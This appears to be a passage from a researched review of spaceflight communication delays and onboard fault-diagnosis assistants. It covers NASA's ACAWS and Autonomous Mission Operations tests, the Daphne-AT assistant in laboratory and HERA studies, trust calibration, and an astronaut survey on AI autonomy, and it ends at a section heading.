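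In a similarly surprising result from the BASALT field tests, advisers in the support centre generally made more "frantic" decisions when the delay was shorter. With a delay of five minutes each way, they felt well connected to the astronauts outside and hurried to influence them. At ten minutes, they knew they could influence less and took a more "measured" approach. Another BASALT study found little or no difference in what participants reported at the two delays, so the longer delay may have changed the mood in the support centre more than the quality of the work.

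Braided Communications found something comparable at much shorter delays. Six pairs of volunteers, recruited from aerospace medicine students, solved problems by voice with delays of 3 to 25 seconds each way. Ratings of the conversation generally fell as the delay grew, but delays under 10 seconds scored worse than delays of about 15. The company suggests that at short delays people talk as they normally would and keep interrupting each other. It sells a tool for delayed communication, and six pairs are far too few to locate a threshold. Still, both findings fit the idea that a delay is especially troublesome when it is just short enough that people act as if there were none.

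### Contact twice a day

A spacecraft can also lose contact for hours when it has no relay satellite or when ground antennas are in use for other work. NASA studied such gaps in its Desert RATS rover tests in the Arizona desert. In 2009, a crew of two had continuous contact for six days, then spent four days alternating between eight hours with contact and four hours without it. Unplanned dropouts spoiled the main comparison of productivity. The quality of the crew's data and observations was slightly lower with the gaps, but not enough to matter in practice.

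Desert RATS 2010 tested continuous contact against contact twice a day. Eight people took part, four at a time, in two rovers on a simulated journey near the Moon's south pole. The planners wanted to know whether continuous coverage was worth its cost, and how crews beyond the Moon could work without live help. Rader and colleagues describe the design but do not report how the two arrangements compared.

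On the undersea NEEMO 14 mission, the crew spent half of the 14 days under a similar arrangement, with contact only twice a day and a delay of 20 minutes each way. Across more than 340 tasks, the team found little difference between the two halves in how many tasks the crew finished or how long the tasks took. This is encouraging for planned work, though counts and times don't show whether the crew did the work equally well.

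During a communication delay, controllers see everything late but in order, whereas a gap in contact leaves them with no information until hours of records arrive at once. If contacts are 12 hours apart, a crew with an unexpected fault waits six hours on average for the next one. If each contact lasts an hour and the round trip takes 40 minutes, the crew can get one question answered during a contact, but not a follow-up. A plan with clear limits would therefore be more useful to the crew before a gap than detailed instructions. After the gap, before sending any new order, controllers would most need a record of what the crew and its software changed and why.

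### Fifteen studies

The NASA review by Karasinski and colleagues found little evidence on any one kind of delay. They coded 52 studies from 48 papers, covering 20 years of research. Only 15 studies were relevant to spaceflight, varied the delay and reported its effects. Four of these tested a remedy, and the other 11 examined how serious the problem was. Each type of task had only a handful of studies. The reviewers want more studies that compare several delays directly and separate the effects of delay from other influences.

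Only two of the 15 studies dealt with delays in the lunar range. In one of the 15, experts guided people through simple ultrasound scans with a delay of 2.5 seconds each way, and the delay made no difference. But the reviewers expect delays of 4 to 12 seconds on coming lunar missions. NASA's flight operations staff, who have the most experience of running missions, consider these delays a lower priority. However, the reviewers' interviews suggest that people overestimate how well they can handle a delay, and that its effects build up over time.

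Upasani, Mosonyi and colleagues (2025), in *Communication Delays in Cislunar Space*, propose an experiment to fill this gap. Pairs of participants, one playing an astronaut and the other a flight controller, would do the same kind of task with delays of 0, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 seconds. The researchers hope to find the delay at which performance starts to drop.

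## The 2012 Deep Space Habitat test: software that diagnoses faults before Earth can

Even with better messages, a crew still has to wait for answers. In May and June 2012, NASA tested whether software could reduce the number of questions a crew needs to ask. The Autonomous Mission Operations experiment had astronauts and flight controllers do the same two hours of work many times, first with existing tools and then with new ones that diagnosed faults on board. *Autonomous Mission Operations*, by Frank, Spirkovska and colleagues, describes the design and results.

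### Two hours on the way home from an asteroid

Four crews took turns in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at the Johnson Space Center. Each crew's commander had flown in space, and experienced trainers and flight controllers played the three flight engineers. Eight controllers supported all four crews from consoles in the mission control building, because NASA didn't have enough people to give each crew its own team.

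In the scenario, the ship was coasting home from an asteroid. The crew had 12 activities, including refilling the tank that watered the ship's plants, checking the hull for meteor damage with an outside camera and finding a missing canister, represented by a plastic egg full of candy. Rush explains in *The Planning Science behind The Autonomous Mission Operations Research Project* that every run had the same timeline so that schedule changes couldn't affect the results.

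The researchers tested one-way delays of 1.2 or 5 seconds, 50 seconds and 300 seconds. They left the shortest delays out of the main analysis because they couldn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of training. At both 50 and 300 seconds, they ran one normal day, two days with equipment failures and two with a medical emergency. They did this with the old tools in May and again with the new ones in June, for a total of 20 runs.

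### A shared procedure display, text messages and ACAWS

With the old tools, the crew and controllers could communicate only by voice. Procedures were static PDF files, so astronauts had to remember which step they were on, and controllers had to ask them. The alarm system reported when a single reading crossed its limit, and people had to work out why.

The new tools included text messaging, which the crew used for anything that wasn't urgent, and a procedure display called WebPD. WebPD highlighted the current step, showed live readings and let the astronaut send commands from the same page. Controllers could see which step each astronaut had reached, with a delay of up to five minutes.

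The third tool was the Advanced Caution and Warning System (ACAWS), which diagnosed faults and recommended procedures. Colombano, Spirkovska and colleagues explain how it works in *A system for fault management for NASA's Deep Space Habitat*. Engineers first build a model of how the components are connected. From the model they derive a table of possible failures and the checks each would cause to fail. When checks fail, the software looks for failures that would explain the pattern.

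Here is a simplified example, in which a power port feeds a converter and the converter feeds two sensors:

| Possible failure | Sensor A | Sensor B | Power at the converter's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| The port | Silent | Silent | No |
| The converter | Silent | Silent | Yes |
| Sensor A | Silent | Reporting | Yes |

If both sensors stop reporting, a fault in sensor A can't be the whole explanation, but the port and the converter are both still possible causes. If the ship has no instrument at the converter's input, ACAWS opens a procedure for an astronaut to check for power there. It uses the result to narrow the list of possible causes, and repeats this until only one remains or it has no more checks to suggest. Once it has a diagnosis, it recommends a repair or a workaround, and the procedure appears in WebPD.

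### One failure, with and without ACAWS

In the runs with equipment failures, supervisors jammed a valve in the simulated water system after 30 minutes and cut off a 28-volt power converter after 75 minutes. With the old tools, the second failure produced "a flood of error messages", the commander Lee Morin wrote in a diary entry published alongside Rush's post. His crew, working with a 50-second delay, traced the problem to the converter, switched it off and on again without success, and planned to replace it the next day.

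With a delay of 300 seconds each way, a crew could have completed at most four exchanges with Earth about the converter before the run ended, even if controllers answered instantly. Morin wrote that with this delay the crew often had to choose between waiting for instructions and going ahead while telling Earth what it intended. Another commander, Rex Walheim, thought the borderline between the two was about 50 seconds. So crews were already considering acting without approval before they had any diagnostic software.

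ACAWS gave the crew a diagnosis and a procedure to follow. One crew member recalled that the software had identified the procedure, "which the ground later confirmed but I had already completed the procedure". Another participant said ACAWS had run most of the procedure itself, so the delay made little difference.

The converter wasn't broken. Before the tests, engineers had moved its power supply to a different port, which a supervisor could switch off while the crew's display still showed the original switch as on. Blaming the converter was correct under the rules of the exercise. But if a real ship's wiring differed from the software's model, the same diagnosis could lead the crew to waste a spare part replacing a working converter.

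### Workload, coordination and finished tasks

After each run, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10, according to how much attention they had to spare. Ratings up to 3 meant the workload was satisfactory, and ratings from 4 to 6 meant it needed reducing. The researchers analysed only the four busiest control positions because the other controllers had too little to do.

| Measure | Change from 50 to 300 seconds | New tools compared with old |
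|---|---|---|
| Crew workload | Rose from 3.25 to 4.1 with old tools, but did not rise with new ones | No significant difference overall |
| Crew's difficulty coordinating with Earth | Rose | Lower |
| Controllers' workload | Rose, but could be chance (p < 0.07) | Lower, but could be chance (p < 0.07) |
| Controllers' difficulty coordinating with the crew | Rose | Lower |
| Activities finished | About one fewer | No clear difference |

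The effect of the delay on crew workload differed significantly between the two sets of tools (interaction F(1,12) = 10.36, p < 0.01). But across both delays combined, the new tools didn't significantly reduce workload. They seem to have protected crews from the extra work of a long delay without making the job easier in general. The claim in the paper's abstract that the tools reduced crew workload is too strong.

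Crew members liked being able to look back at a text message instead of writing down what they heard. The two sides also communicated less overall, even when the researchers counted text messages as speech. Text made up only about 11 percent of communication with a 50-second delay and 13 percent with a 300-second delay, so the tools had removed some of the need to talk. But with less voice traffic, Walheim found it harder to keep track of what his crewmates were doing.

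Controllers could follow the crew's progress without asking, but one complained that two text windows and the voice channels "made more things to monitor". They also spent more time watching, because they could now see every step. With the new tools, the correlation between the crew's workload and the difficulty of coordinating with Earth fell from 0.43 to 0.29. For controllers, it stayed at 0.51.

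Frank and colleagues suspect that the delay had little effect on task completion because the participants had attention to spare and tried harder. The habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft, and participants rated its realism at 3.1 out of 5. In a more demanding emergency, extra effort might not have made up for the delay.

### What a late confirmation is worth

In the 2012 test, mission control's approval sometimes came after the work was done. One controller said ACAWS guided the crew so well that "there was little need for us to do anything other than concur".

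A late confirmation can still prevent harm if the crew has taken only steps it can undo. For example, the crew could switch to a backup converter immediately but wait for Earth's opinion before using its only spare. A late reply can also stop the crew from repeating a mistake the next time the same alarm sounds.

The value of a confirmation also depends on how controllers reach it. Suppose ACAWS makes 100 diagnoses, 10 of them wrong, and controllers never reject a correct one. Controllers who work from the raw telemetry might catch eight of the errors and confirm 92 diagnoses, of which about 2 percent are wrong. Controllers who mostly look at the software's answer might catch only one error and confirm 99 diagnoses, of which about 9 percent are wrong, so their approval gives the crew almost no new information.

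The 2012 controllers could see the same ACAWS diagnosis as the crew, and one participant was pleased that both sides could "come to common agreement with ACAWS". Sharing the diagnosis probably made coordination easier, but it also made the ground's agreement weaker evidence that the diagnosis was right. To address this, at least one controller could diagnose the fault from telemetry before looking at the software's answer, which wouldn't slow down a crew that had already started work.

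The experiment can't show how well people would have caught a wrong diagnosis. The supervisors chose the two failures in advance from systems that the software's models covered, and Frank and colleagues describe no case in which ACAWS was wrong. If it had misdiagnosed a fault, controllers would still have received the original readings, but after a delay. By the time they asked for another test, the crew might have carried out the wrong repair and changed the system, making the true fault harder to find.

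### Practice and other explanations

Every crew used the old tools first. The June runs repeated the two equipment failures from May, and each crew faced the same combinations of delay and scenario. By then, the participants had good reason to suspect the valve and the converter. The medical emergency changed from urinary retention to a kidney stone, which starts with similar symptoms and requires a similar ultrasound examination.

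Practice would probably have reduced workload at both delays, so it doesn't easily explain why the new tools helped only at the longer one. But the crews may have learned in May how to organise their work around long waits, and learning unfamiliar software may have cancelled the benefit of practice at the 50-second delay. NASA could have separated these effects by having half the crews start with the new tools.

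It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from ACAWS. The crews received all the new tools at once, and only two of the five runs in each condition included equipment failures, so ACAWS had no planned fault to diagnose in the other three. Text messages and the procedure display may account for much of the workload results. Frank and colleagues recommend testing each tool separately.

### Ten days with three levels of automation

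In September 2012, four people lived in the habitat for ten days while NASA tested ACAWS together with software that could reroute power. Colombano and colleagues describe three ways of responding to a power failure. The crew could carry out the whole procedure, the crew could confirm it and let the software do the rest, or the software could reroute the power by itself and inform the crew afterwards.

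The crew had to restore the carbon dioxide and oxygen sensors within ten minutes. With a delay of five minutes each way, asking Earth for permission would use up all of that time. In the fully automatic mode, the crew, like the controllers in June, learned about decisions after they had been carried out. Colombano and colleagues don't compare how well people spotted errors in the three modes. That comparison would have been useful for deciding how much the software should do without asking.

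### Seven months with a water analyser

NASA then tried similar software on the space station in a seven-month experiment that included the winter of 2014–15. Frank, Iverson and colleagues describe the experiment in *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*. Astronauts used the software to manage a machine that measures organic carbon in their drinking water. They judged whether the machine was working properly, recommended what to do about faults and requested its next tests and maintenance. Controllers still made the final decisions about the schedule and compared the crew's requests with their own.

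The first time an astronaut used the software to check a water sample from a bag, it helped the astronaut work out that the analyser had stopped early because the bag was underfilled. "I looked at the bag, and sure enough the bag was empty", a crew member said later. The astronaut then called Houston with the right next step, without the series of questions that this fault had caused before.

Astronauts correctly judged whether the analyser was working normally in 14 of 15 cases. That is only three more than someone would have got right by always answering "normal", because the analyser was working normally in 11 cases. The crew recognised three of the four abnormal cases.

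The diagnostic software's score is more misleading. Frank and colleagues report that it was correct in 57 of 59 analyses, or 96 percent, but 55 of the 59 involved no fault. The software detected all four faults but got the cause of two wrong. A separate program that looked for unusual behaviour gave ten warnings, and experts agreed with only five.

In one of the wrong diagnoses, the real cause was a bad container of buffer, a chemical the machine uses. The engineers had not included this failure in the software's model. The software's diagnosis was an empty sample bag, even though this test took its water through a hose. It recommended checking for leaks, and so did the crew. This case apparently counts as a success in the crew's score of 14 out of 15, because the astronaut correctly noticed that something was wrong.

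An astronaut could check the underfilled bag by looking at it, but probably had no easy way to check the buffer. Still, someone who remembered that the test didn't use a bag might have questioned the diagnosis. A display could help by listing the assumptions behind each diagnosis, such as "this test used a bag".

In the other case, the software attributed a high temperature to the analyser's chiller when the whole cabin was too warm. It didn't have access to the cabin's temperature, though a description of one of its graphs mentioned a warm cabin as a possible cause. NASA found both errors by comparing the diagnoses with the actual causes. People on Earth could still do this kind of review for a crew at Mars, because it isn't urgent.

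Frank and colleagues say the experiment "conclusively demonstrated" that a crew can use such software to manage plans and respond to faults. Four faults are too few for such a strong conclusion. The experiment covered only the analyser and the station's laptops, which the crew spent at most ten minutes a week managing. Together, the analyser and laptops had 277 possible faults, compared with about 13,000 for the whole station.

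### Keeping the models in step

During the water analyser experiment, NASA kept four copies of the software on Earth. Two were for development. A third displayed the files from the station so that controllers could see what the crew saw. The fourth reprocessed the analyser's data to check that the onboard software was working properly. This check could reveal a computing error in orbit, but not a gap in the model, such as the missing buffer fault.

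Even on the station, the two sides sometimes had different information. The software's scheduling recommendations were wrong in 3 of 31 cases, and two of these errors involved outdated plans. In one case, the analyser's activities hadn't reached the station. In the other, controllers moved a calibration check forward by a week, and the crew made its recommendation before the new schedule arrived. Signal travel time caused neither error, but a long delay would give such differences more time to cause trouble.

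If the copies match, controllers can use theirs to make up for some of the delay. Suppose controllers see a fault that occurred 20 minutes ago. Their copy of the software gives them the same diagnosis and procedure that the crew received. They can then estimate which step the crew will have reached when a reply from Earth arrives in another 20 minutes, and give advice about the steps after that.

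This works only if both copies are the same version and have the same data, including anything an astronaut has typed in. The crew must also have followed the recommendation. The spacecraft would therefore need to send Earth the software version, the crew's observations and its decision, along with the telemetry. Software that kept learning during the flight would make this harder. Jeremy Frank, who led the 2012 project, expected NASA to avoid that. "We're not going to have our spacecraft learn" in flight, he said in a 2020 talk reported in ASU News' *Autonomous spacecraft?*

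ACAWS has also run on the ground with live data from the first flight of NASA's Orion capsule, in 2014. Operators could ask it which further failure would do the most damage. This would be a good job for controllers on Earth during a Mars emergency, because they could prepare for the next failure while the crew deals with the first. Their work would still be useful when it arrived 20 minutes later.

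Later tests on the station let astronauts do a more complicated job, powering up a rack of scientific equipment. *AMO-EXPRESS-2.5* (Allen, Elkins and colleagues, 2021) explains that this can take 40 minutes and normally requires three controllers and 57 commands. In earlier tests, the crew started an automatic sequence at a time planners had chosen. The new test, planned for late 2021, would let an astronaut choose the time that day, start the sequence and respond to any problems, while a copy of the software on Earth tracked the sequence.

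The rack in the new test would be a simulation, so NASA could introduce faults on purpose, including some that the automatic system couldn't fix. This tests oversight better than waiting seven months for four faults to happen by chance. Allen and colleagues wrote before the test, so they give no results. In their design, the crew's scheduling tool could read the station's official plan but couldn't change it, so the two records could easily diverge. Astronauts would have to check the tool itself for the current time of the power-up.

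Other researchers want more detailed models. Li, Crues and colleagues, in *A Simulation Based Investigation of High Latency Space Systems Operations*, simulated a habitat's life support, power and cooling to study how a crew and mission control could run them together across long delays. *Integrating Human-In-The-Loop AI to Tackle Space Communication Delay Challenges* (Mavrakis, Law and Shum, 2025) proposes putting "digital twins" on board, which are virtual replicas kept up to date with data from the real equipment. A crew could try out a repair on the replica first. A replica would have revealed the bad buffer only if the buffer had been included in the model.

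Mavrakis and colleagues also suggest diagnosing damage with vision-language models, AI systems that can reason about both images and text. These might identify problems that nobody had listed in advance. But the researchers warn that such a model could produce plausible but false answers, and that there may be too little spacecraft data to train it on. Their example is the station's robotic arm, which a small piece of space debris damaged in 2021. Engineers studied pictures of the arm for about two weeks before deciding it could go back to work, and Mavrakis and colleagues think an onboard model could save a Mars crew that time.

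The round-trip communication delay would account for only about 45 minutes of that time, even with Mars at its farthest. The crew would save the rest by accepting the model's judgment instead of waiting for the engineers to finish their analysis. If the arm isn't urgently needed, the crew could send the model's assessment to Earth with the pictures and let the engineers check it.

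## Daphne-AT: an AI assistant tested in the laboratory and in isolation

The 2012 tests of ACAWS did not establish how much the diagnostic software helped or whether people would notice its mistakes. A later NASA-funded project at Texas A&M University tested a diagnostic assistant, Daphne-AT, by itself. People solved simulated faults with and without it, first in a laboratory and then in NASA's HERA habitat. The team also gave people assistants of high, medium and low accuracy to see whether their trust would change to match.

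### From a sensor reading to a procedure

Daphne-AT deals with faults in life support. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Dutta and colleagues, 2021) describes its two sources of information, which are live telemetry from the habitat and a knowledge graph. The graph is a database of several hundred linked facts about the habitat's components, how they can fail and which procedure fixes each failure. The engineers built it mainly from procedures that earlier HERA crews had used. Daphne-AT takes most of its answers from this graph, whereas a language model composes answers from patterns in its training text.

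If carbon dioxide starts to rise in the cabin, the software works roughly as follows:

1. It compares the reading with the normal range and alerts the crew when the level is too high.
2. It searches for known faults that would produce the same pattern of readings, such as a clogged filter.
3. It lists the likely causes in order, and later versions explain the ranking.
4. It shows the procedure for the cause the astronaut is considering, and the astronaut does the work.

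Telemetry isn't always enough to complete step 3. In *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues give the example of a fault that could be either a clogged filter or a bad sensor. An astronaut could look at the filter, but the first version of Daphne-AT couldn't use what the astronaut saw. The team therefore planned a version that would ask for the inspection and update its diagnosis with the result.

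Suppose the telemetry makes a clogged filter 60 percent likely and a bad sensor 40 percent likely. The astronaut looks and sees no blockage, but such a check misses one blockage in ten. The weight of the first explanation falls to 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06, while the second stays at 0.40. The chance of a clogged filter is therefore 0.06 / 0.46, or about 13 percent, so a bad sensor is now the more likely explanation. The crew still shouldn't ignore the alarm, because a 13 percent chance that the air is getting worse is too high. A reading from a second sensor would be a sensible next step.

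An October 2026 prototype, described in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (2026), extends this idea to robots. When a question about a fault is unresolved, the system prompts a crew member or robot to collect the missing evidence. A robot could take readings in a compartment that might be dangerous to enter. The crew authorises the response. The system records observations, inferences and actions separately, which should help the crew tell measurements from guesses in a diagnosis. So far the researchers have shown only that the parts work together, and haven't measured whether people diagnose faults better with the system.

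### Twelve students and a virtual habitat

The Texas A&M team built 18 fault scenarios and first tried Daphne-AT on five people, who had two hours of training and then solved four faults with it and four without. The results were promising enough for a larger experiment. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, by Josan, Dutta and colleagues, describes that experiment, in which twelve people with science and engineering backgrounds, on average about 25 years old, worked in a 3D model of the HERA habitat. Each had one session with Daphne-AT and one without, with five time-sensitive faults per session. One fault was a breakdown of the machine that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

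| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 | 0.002 |
| Mental workload | 45.5 | 66.0 | 0.002 |
| Situational awareness | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.052 |

Participants resolved 82 percent of the faults with the assistant and 54 percent without it, and they took less time with it, according to Texas A&M Engineering. The gains are large, but participants still failed to resolve nearly one fault in five with its help.

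Situational awareness is how well someone understands what is happening around them. It matters because an assistant could make work easier by letting people stop following the problem. The experiment showed no sign of this, but participants rated their own awareness, and people who have lost track of a situation may not know it. The sources also describe the result differently. Josan and colleagues call the increase marginal, and Texas A&M Engineering reports no significant change. But Selva, Josan and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title as the 2021 paper, list situational awareness among the significant improvements. The p-value was 0.052, so the more cautious descriptions are better.

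The students were new to the habitat and its procedures, so much of the benefit may have come from finding the right procedure quickly, which an experienced crew can already do.

### Eight crews in HERA

The HERA tests began with a mission that ran from October to December 2021. Each of the four crew members first solved six faults alone, three with Daphne-AT and three without. The crew then worked as a group on six harder faults, again with the assistant for half of them. According to Bell (2023), crews of four in that series of missions spent 45 days in a 149-cubic-metre habitat on a simulated trip to Phobos, a moon of Mars. The communication delay grew during the mission.

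After the first mission, Selva and colleagues wrote that all results so far showed significant improvements in performance. Eight crews eventually took part, including NASA engineers and pilots, but Texas A&M Engineering reports that Daphne-AT did not significantly affect how long they took to resolve faults.

Daphne-AT may have made a difference even though the result wasn't significant. If every crew followed the first crew's schedule, the groups solved 24 faults with Daphne-AT and 24 without. Some faults take much longer than others, so a comparison this small could easily miss a modest time saving. An assistant is also worth having if it takes two minutes to consult but stops a crew from replacing the wrong part, and a comparison of average times could miss that benefit if such mistakes are rare.

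In the laboratory people could talk to Daphne-AT, but speech recognition got much worse in the HERA habitat, probably because of echoes. The software confused words such as "two" and "too", and crew members needed a way to call it while their hands were busy with equipment. The team dropped the natural-language interface for the HERA missions, so a crew member repairing a pump presumably had to stop and look at a screen.

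### Why the benefit didn't carry over

Daniel Selva, who leads the project, thinks the difference is partly due to training and experience. The HERA crews were professionals, had more time with the assistant, and practised on more faults. Selva adds that the team had a limited number of faults to show them. The crews may therefore have come to recognise the scenarios and no longer needed a diagnosis.

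The outline of *More AI in Space* (2025), a This Week in Space interview with Selva, also lists emergency charts, interface design and task complexity. A chart that matches each alarm with a response does much of what the first version of Daphne-AT did. It also can't crash and takes a second to read. For faults already documented, a crew with a good chart may gain little from software that retrieves the same instructions.

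The team didn't test any of these explanations separately. The laboratory and HERA studies differed in who took part, how much they had practised, which interface they used and how long they had been in isolation. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compares the students with the HERA crews as novices and experts, but this comparison doesn't separate experience from the other differences. Researchers could test the effect of experience by putting trained crews in the virtual habitat, and the effect of the charts by removing them for half of the faults.

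Experts need the least help with familiar problems, so the HERA study may have tested the assistant where it could help least. A more useful test would give experts faults that they have never seen and that no chart covers, although a knowledge graph built from existing procedures may not help much with those either. If so, Daphne-AT would be most valuable to a non-expert, such as a ship's doctor who has to fix the air system because the engineer is ill.

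### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and neglect

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability warrants. People over-rely on a system when they accept its advice even though it is wrong, and neglect it when they ignore advice that is right. Marquez, Sullivan and Karasinski (2022) write in *The Role of Trust and Usability in Enabling Spaceflight Crew Autonomy* that people are unlikely to use a system they don't trust and may rely too heavily on one they trust too much.

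To avoid both errors, a crew needs to know more than an assistant's average accuracy. Suppose the assistant is right about 76 of 80 familiar faults but only 4 of 20 new ones, while a crew working alone is right about 60 percent of either kind.

| How the crew uses the assistant | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always ignores it | 60 |
| Always follows it | 80 |
| Follows it on familiar faults only | 88 |

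A crew that always follows the assistant relies on it too much when a fault is new. The best crew trusts the assistant on average as much as its record warrants, but stops relying on it for new faults. To do that, the crew needs some sign that a fault is new, which the assistant may not provide because it can present a wrong match in the same way as a right one.

### What the trust scores measure

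The Texas A&M team measured trust with a standard questionnaire of 12 statements, some positive, such as whether the system is reliable, and some negative, such as whether it is deceptive. Josan (2024), in *Effects of Using a Virtual Assistant on Human Trust in Automation*, gives the average scores:

| Setting | People | Trust score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, working alone | 12 | 30.67 | 2.83 |
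| HERA, working alone | 16 | 25.95 | 3.03 |
| HERA, working in groups | 16 | 30.60 | 3.14 |

The HERA scores cover four of the eight crews. Josan doesn't state the range of the scale, so it's unclear whether 30 is high or low. People usually answer each statement from 1 to 7. If the researchers reversed the negative answers and added everything up, scores could run from 12 to 84, and 30 would be low. If they subtracted the five negative answers from the seven positive ones, scores could run from −28 to 44, and 30 would be high. The second method fits better with the laboratory finding that more than 70 percent of participants considered Daphne-AT reliable and trustworthy.

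The same 16 people gave scores 4.65 points higher in groups than alone. That difference is only about one standard error, but this estimate treats the two sets of ratings as independent, and a comparison within each person could be more precise. If the difference is real, people may have trusted the assistant more because they knew it better or needed it more, since the group sessions in the first HERA mission came after the solo ones and used harder faults. Crewmates may also have talked each other into trusting it.

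These scores show how people felt about Daphne-AT, but neither the laboratory test nor the HERA test compared the scores with how often the assistant was right. A higher score is therefore not necessarily better, and 25.95 might be too high for a crew with an unreliable assistant.

People can also trust software for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Marquez and colleagues asked 31 people to use the scheduling tool Playbook and then rate it. Trust averaged 5.94 out of 7, and it correlated about as strongly with how attractive people found the tool (r = 0.69) as with how dependable they found it (r = 0.67). The tool worked consistently throughout, so high trust was reasonable. The researchers suggest improving trust through better usability, which seems harmless for a tool as consistent as Playbook. But a more pleasant screen could make a crew trust a poor diagnostic assistant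 more without making the assistant any safer.

### When the assistant was wrong

In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 30 people to an AI agent with high, medium or low accuracy. Each person diagnosed faults in two sessions, and the agent explained its recommendations in only one of them.

The agent's accuracy significantly affected how well people diagnosed the faults, how hard they found the work and how confident they were in their answers. It did not significantly affect their trust in the agent or their situational awareness. Explanations, however, raised trust and situational awareness as well as performance and confidence.

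So trust did not measurably rise and fall with the agent's accuracy, as calibrated trust would. If the three groups were equal, each had only ten people, and a comparison between two groups of that size reliably detects only differences of more than one standard deviation. Accuracy may therefore have had a smaller effect on trust that the experiment missed. But the same groups were large enough to show effects on performance, workload and confidence, so it seems safe to conclude that trust responded less to the agent's accuracy than a crew would want.

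Dutta and colleagues suggest that explanations may make people more likely to follow an agent's recommendations. For oversight, greater trust and compliance are encouraging only if explanations also help people reject wrong recommendations. The reported gains in trust are averages over all three levels of accuracy, so they don't show whether explanations do this. A clear account of why the filter must be clogged could help an astronaut spot a false assumption, or could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

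Psychologists can measure this with a number called d′ ("d prime"), which describes how well someone distinguishes two kinds of cases:

d′ = z(share of correct advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Someone who accepts 90 percent of correct advice and 30 percent of wrong advice scores 1.28 + 0.52, or 1.8. Someone who accepts 90 percent of each gets a score of zero, however reliable the assistant is.

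*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* reports an experiment that used d′ with an automated adviser called SAM. People became better at judging SAM's advice with experience, but only when the inflection of its voice carried information that helped them predict its performance. Experience made no difference when the voice was monotone or its inflections were meaningless. People's ratings of trust also matched their behaviour only when the inflections were meaningful. This is a reason for caution about the HERA scores, because a crew's questionnaire answers may not predict whether it will follow the assistant in an emergency. The experiment also suggests that a crew won't learn when to doubt an assistant, even after months of living with it, unless something distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

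An assistant can signal how unsure it is. In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), Daphne either described the likelihood of each cause in words or gave a number with a detailed justification. Participants did significantly worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the detailed version was particularly helpful in those cases. If carbon dioxide were rising, for example, Daphne might replace "a clogged filter is likely" with "there is a 55 percent chance that a filter is clogged, because airflow has fallen, although a bad sensor could also explain the reading".

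Scores help less when the true cause isn't on the list. If they cover only faults in the knowledge graph, the software could give a familiar fault 90 percent when the real problem is one nobody entered. The missing buffer fault in the space station's water analyser was a mistake of this kind. A "none of these" entry, with a score that rises when the readings match no known fault well, would at least warn the crew.

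### What astronauts say they want

*Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University, reports a survey of likely users. Anderson sent it to 73 people in NASA's astronaut office and 50 in its analog astronaut office. Of these 123, 27 began the survey in June and July 2025 and 25 finished it.

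None of the 27 wanted AI to make decisions fully autonomously. Sixteen favoured collaboration between people and AI, and 14 favoured human decisions with AI as a tool, so at least three chose both. Nearly all wanted a human override available at all times, which NASA's rules already require for most high-level automation. Most somewhat trusted AI in high-stakes settings, but few trusted it fully.

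Anderson also described four situations to respondents: running life support, routine checks, a broken carbon dioxide scrubber with a working backup, and a hole in the hull. In all four, the most popular role for the AI was as an assistant that carries out commands under supervision, though the answers varied somewhat. Respondents generally wanted greater reliability when the danger was greater, and in one situation 92 percent wanted the AI to be free of errors at least 99 percent of the time. They would accept only minimal risk from AI failures in life support, navigation and emergencies. More would accept moderate or severe risk in scientific experiments, where a failure might mean lost data rather than deaths.

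These figures are all rough because only 20 percent of those invited responded. Anderson calculates a margin of error of 17.6 percentage points, but this assumes that the 25 respondents are a random sample. They chose to answer, and people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to respond. Analog astronauts were 41 percent of those invited but 63 percent of those who began the survey, and only eight respondents had flown in space. The unanimous result is also uncertain. If 11 of the 123 people invited wanted fully autonomous AI, a random sample of 27 would miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. The survey is good evidence that many future users want to stay in charge, but it doesn't reliably measure how many.

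The written comments are more informative than some of the percentages. One respondent wanted to "freeze" the AI before flight so that the version on Earth would stay identical. Another would accept a system that couldn't explain every decision if it had outperformed humans, although most respondents wanted full explanations. A third said the acceptable risk depends on whether the system could injure someone or destroy equipment faster than a person could step in. This is the time to harm again, and because it varies within "life support", a single answer about that category can be misleading. A person has time to supervise the response to a slow drift in humidity, but not to a burst oxygen line.

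Preferences on a survey can also differ from what people accept in practice. Astronauts on the space station live with software that automatically stops the ventilation after an ammonia alarm, and they probably would not want it to wait for a command. So some people who reject "fully autonomous" AI may be objecting to a machine with general authority over them, and might be content with one that takes a few agreed actions quickly.

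Engineers would struggle to verify that an assistant meets the demand for 99 percent reliability. To be 95 percent confident that it errs less than 1 percent of the time, they would need about 300 representative tests in a row without a mistake. If all eight HERA crews followed the first crew's schedule, they used Daphne-AT on only 120 faults, probably with many repeats. Crews would have to learn how reliable the assistant is partly by using it, and the experiment with varied accuracy suggests that their trust would be a poor measure of its reliability.

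Respondents expected to supervise the AI and override it when necessary, but the survey didn't ask them to catch an actual mistake. The people who worked with a less accurate agent were in a different study, so nobody can compare what a person intended with what that person did. Researchers could make that comparison in HERA by asking crews how they would use an assistant, then planting a few wrong diagnoses among the correct ones and counting how many the crews reject.

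## A medical assistant for crews without a doctor

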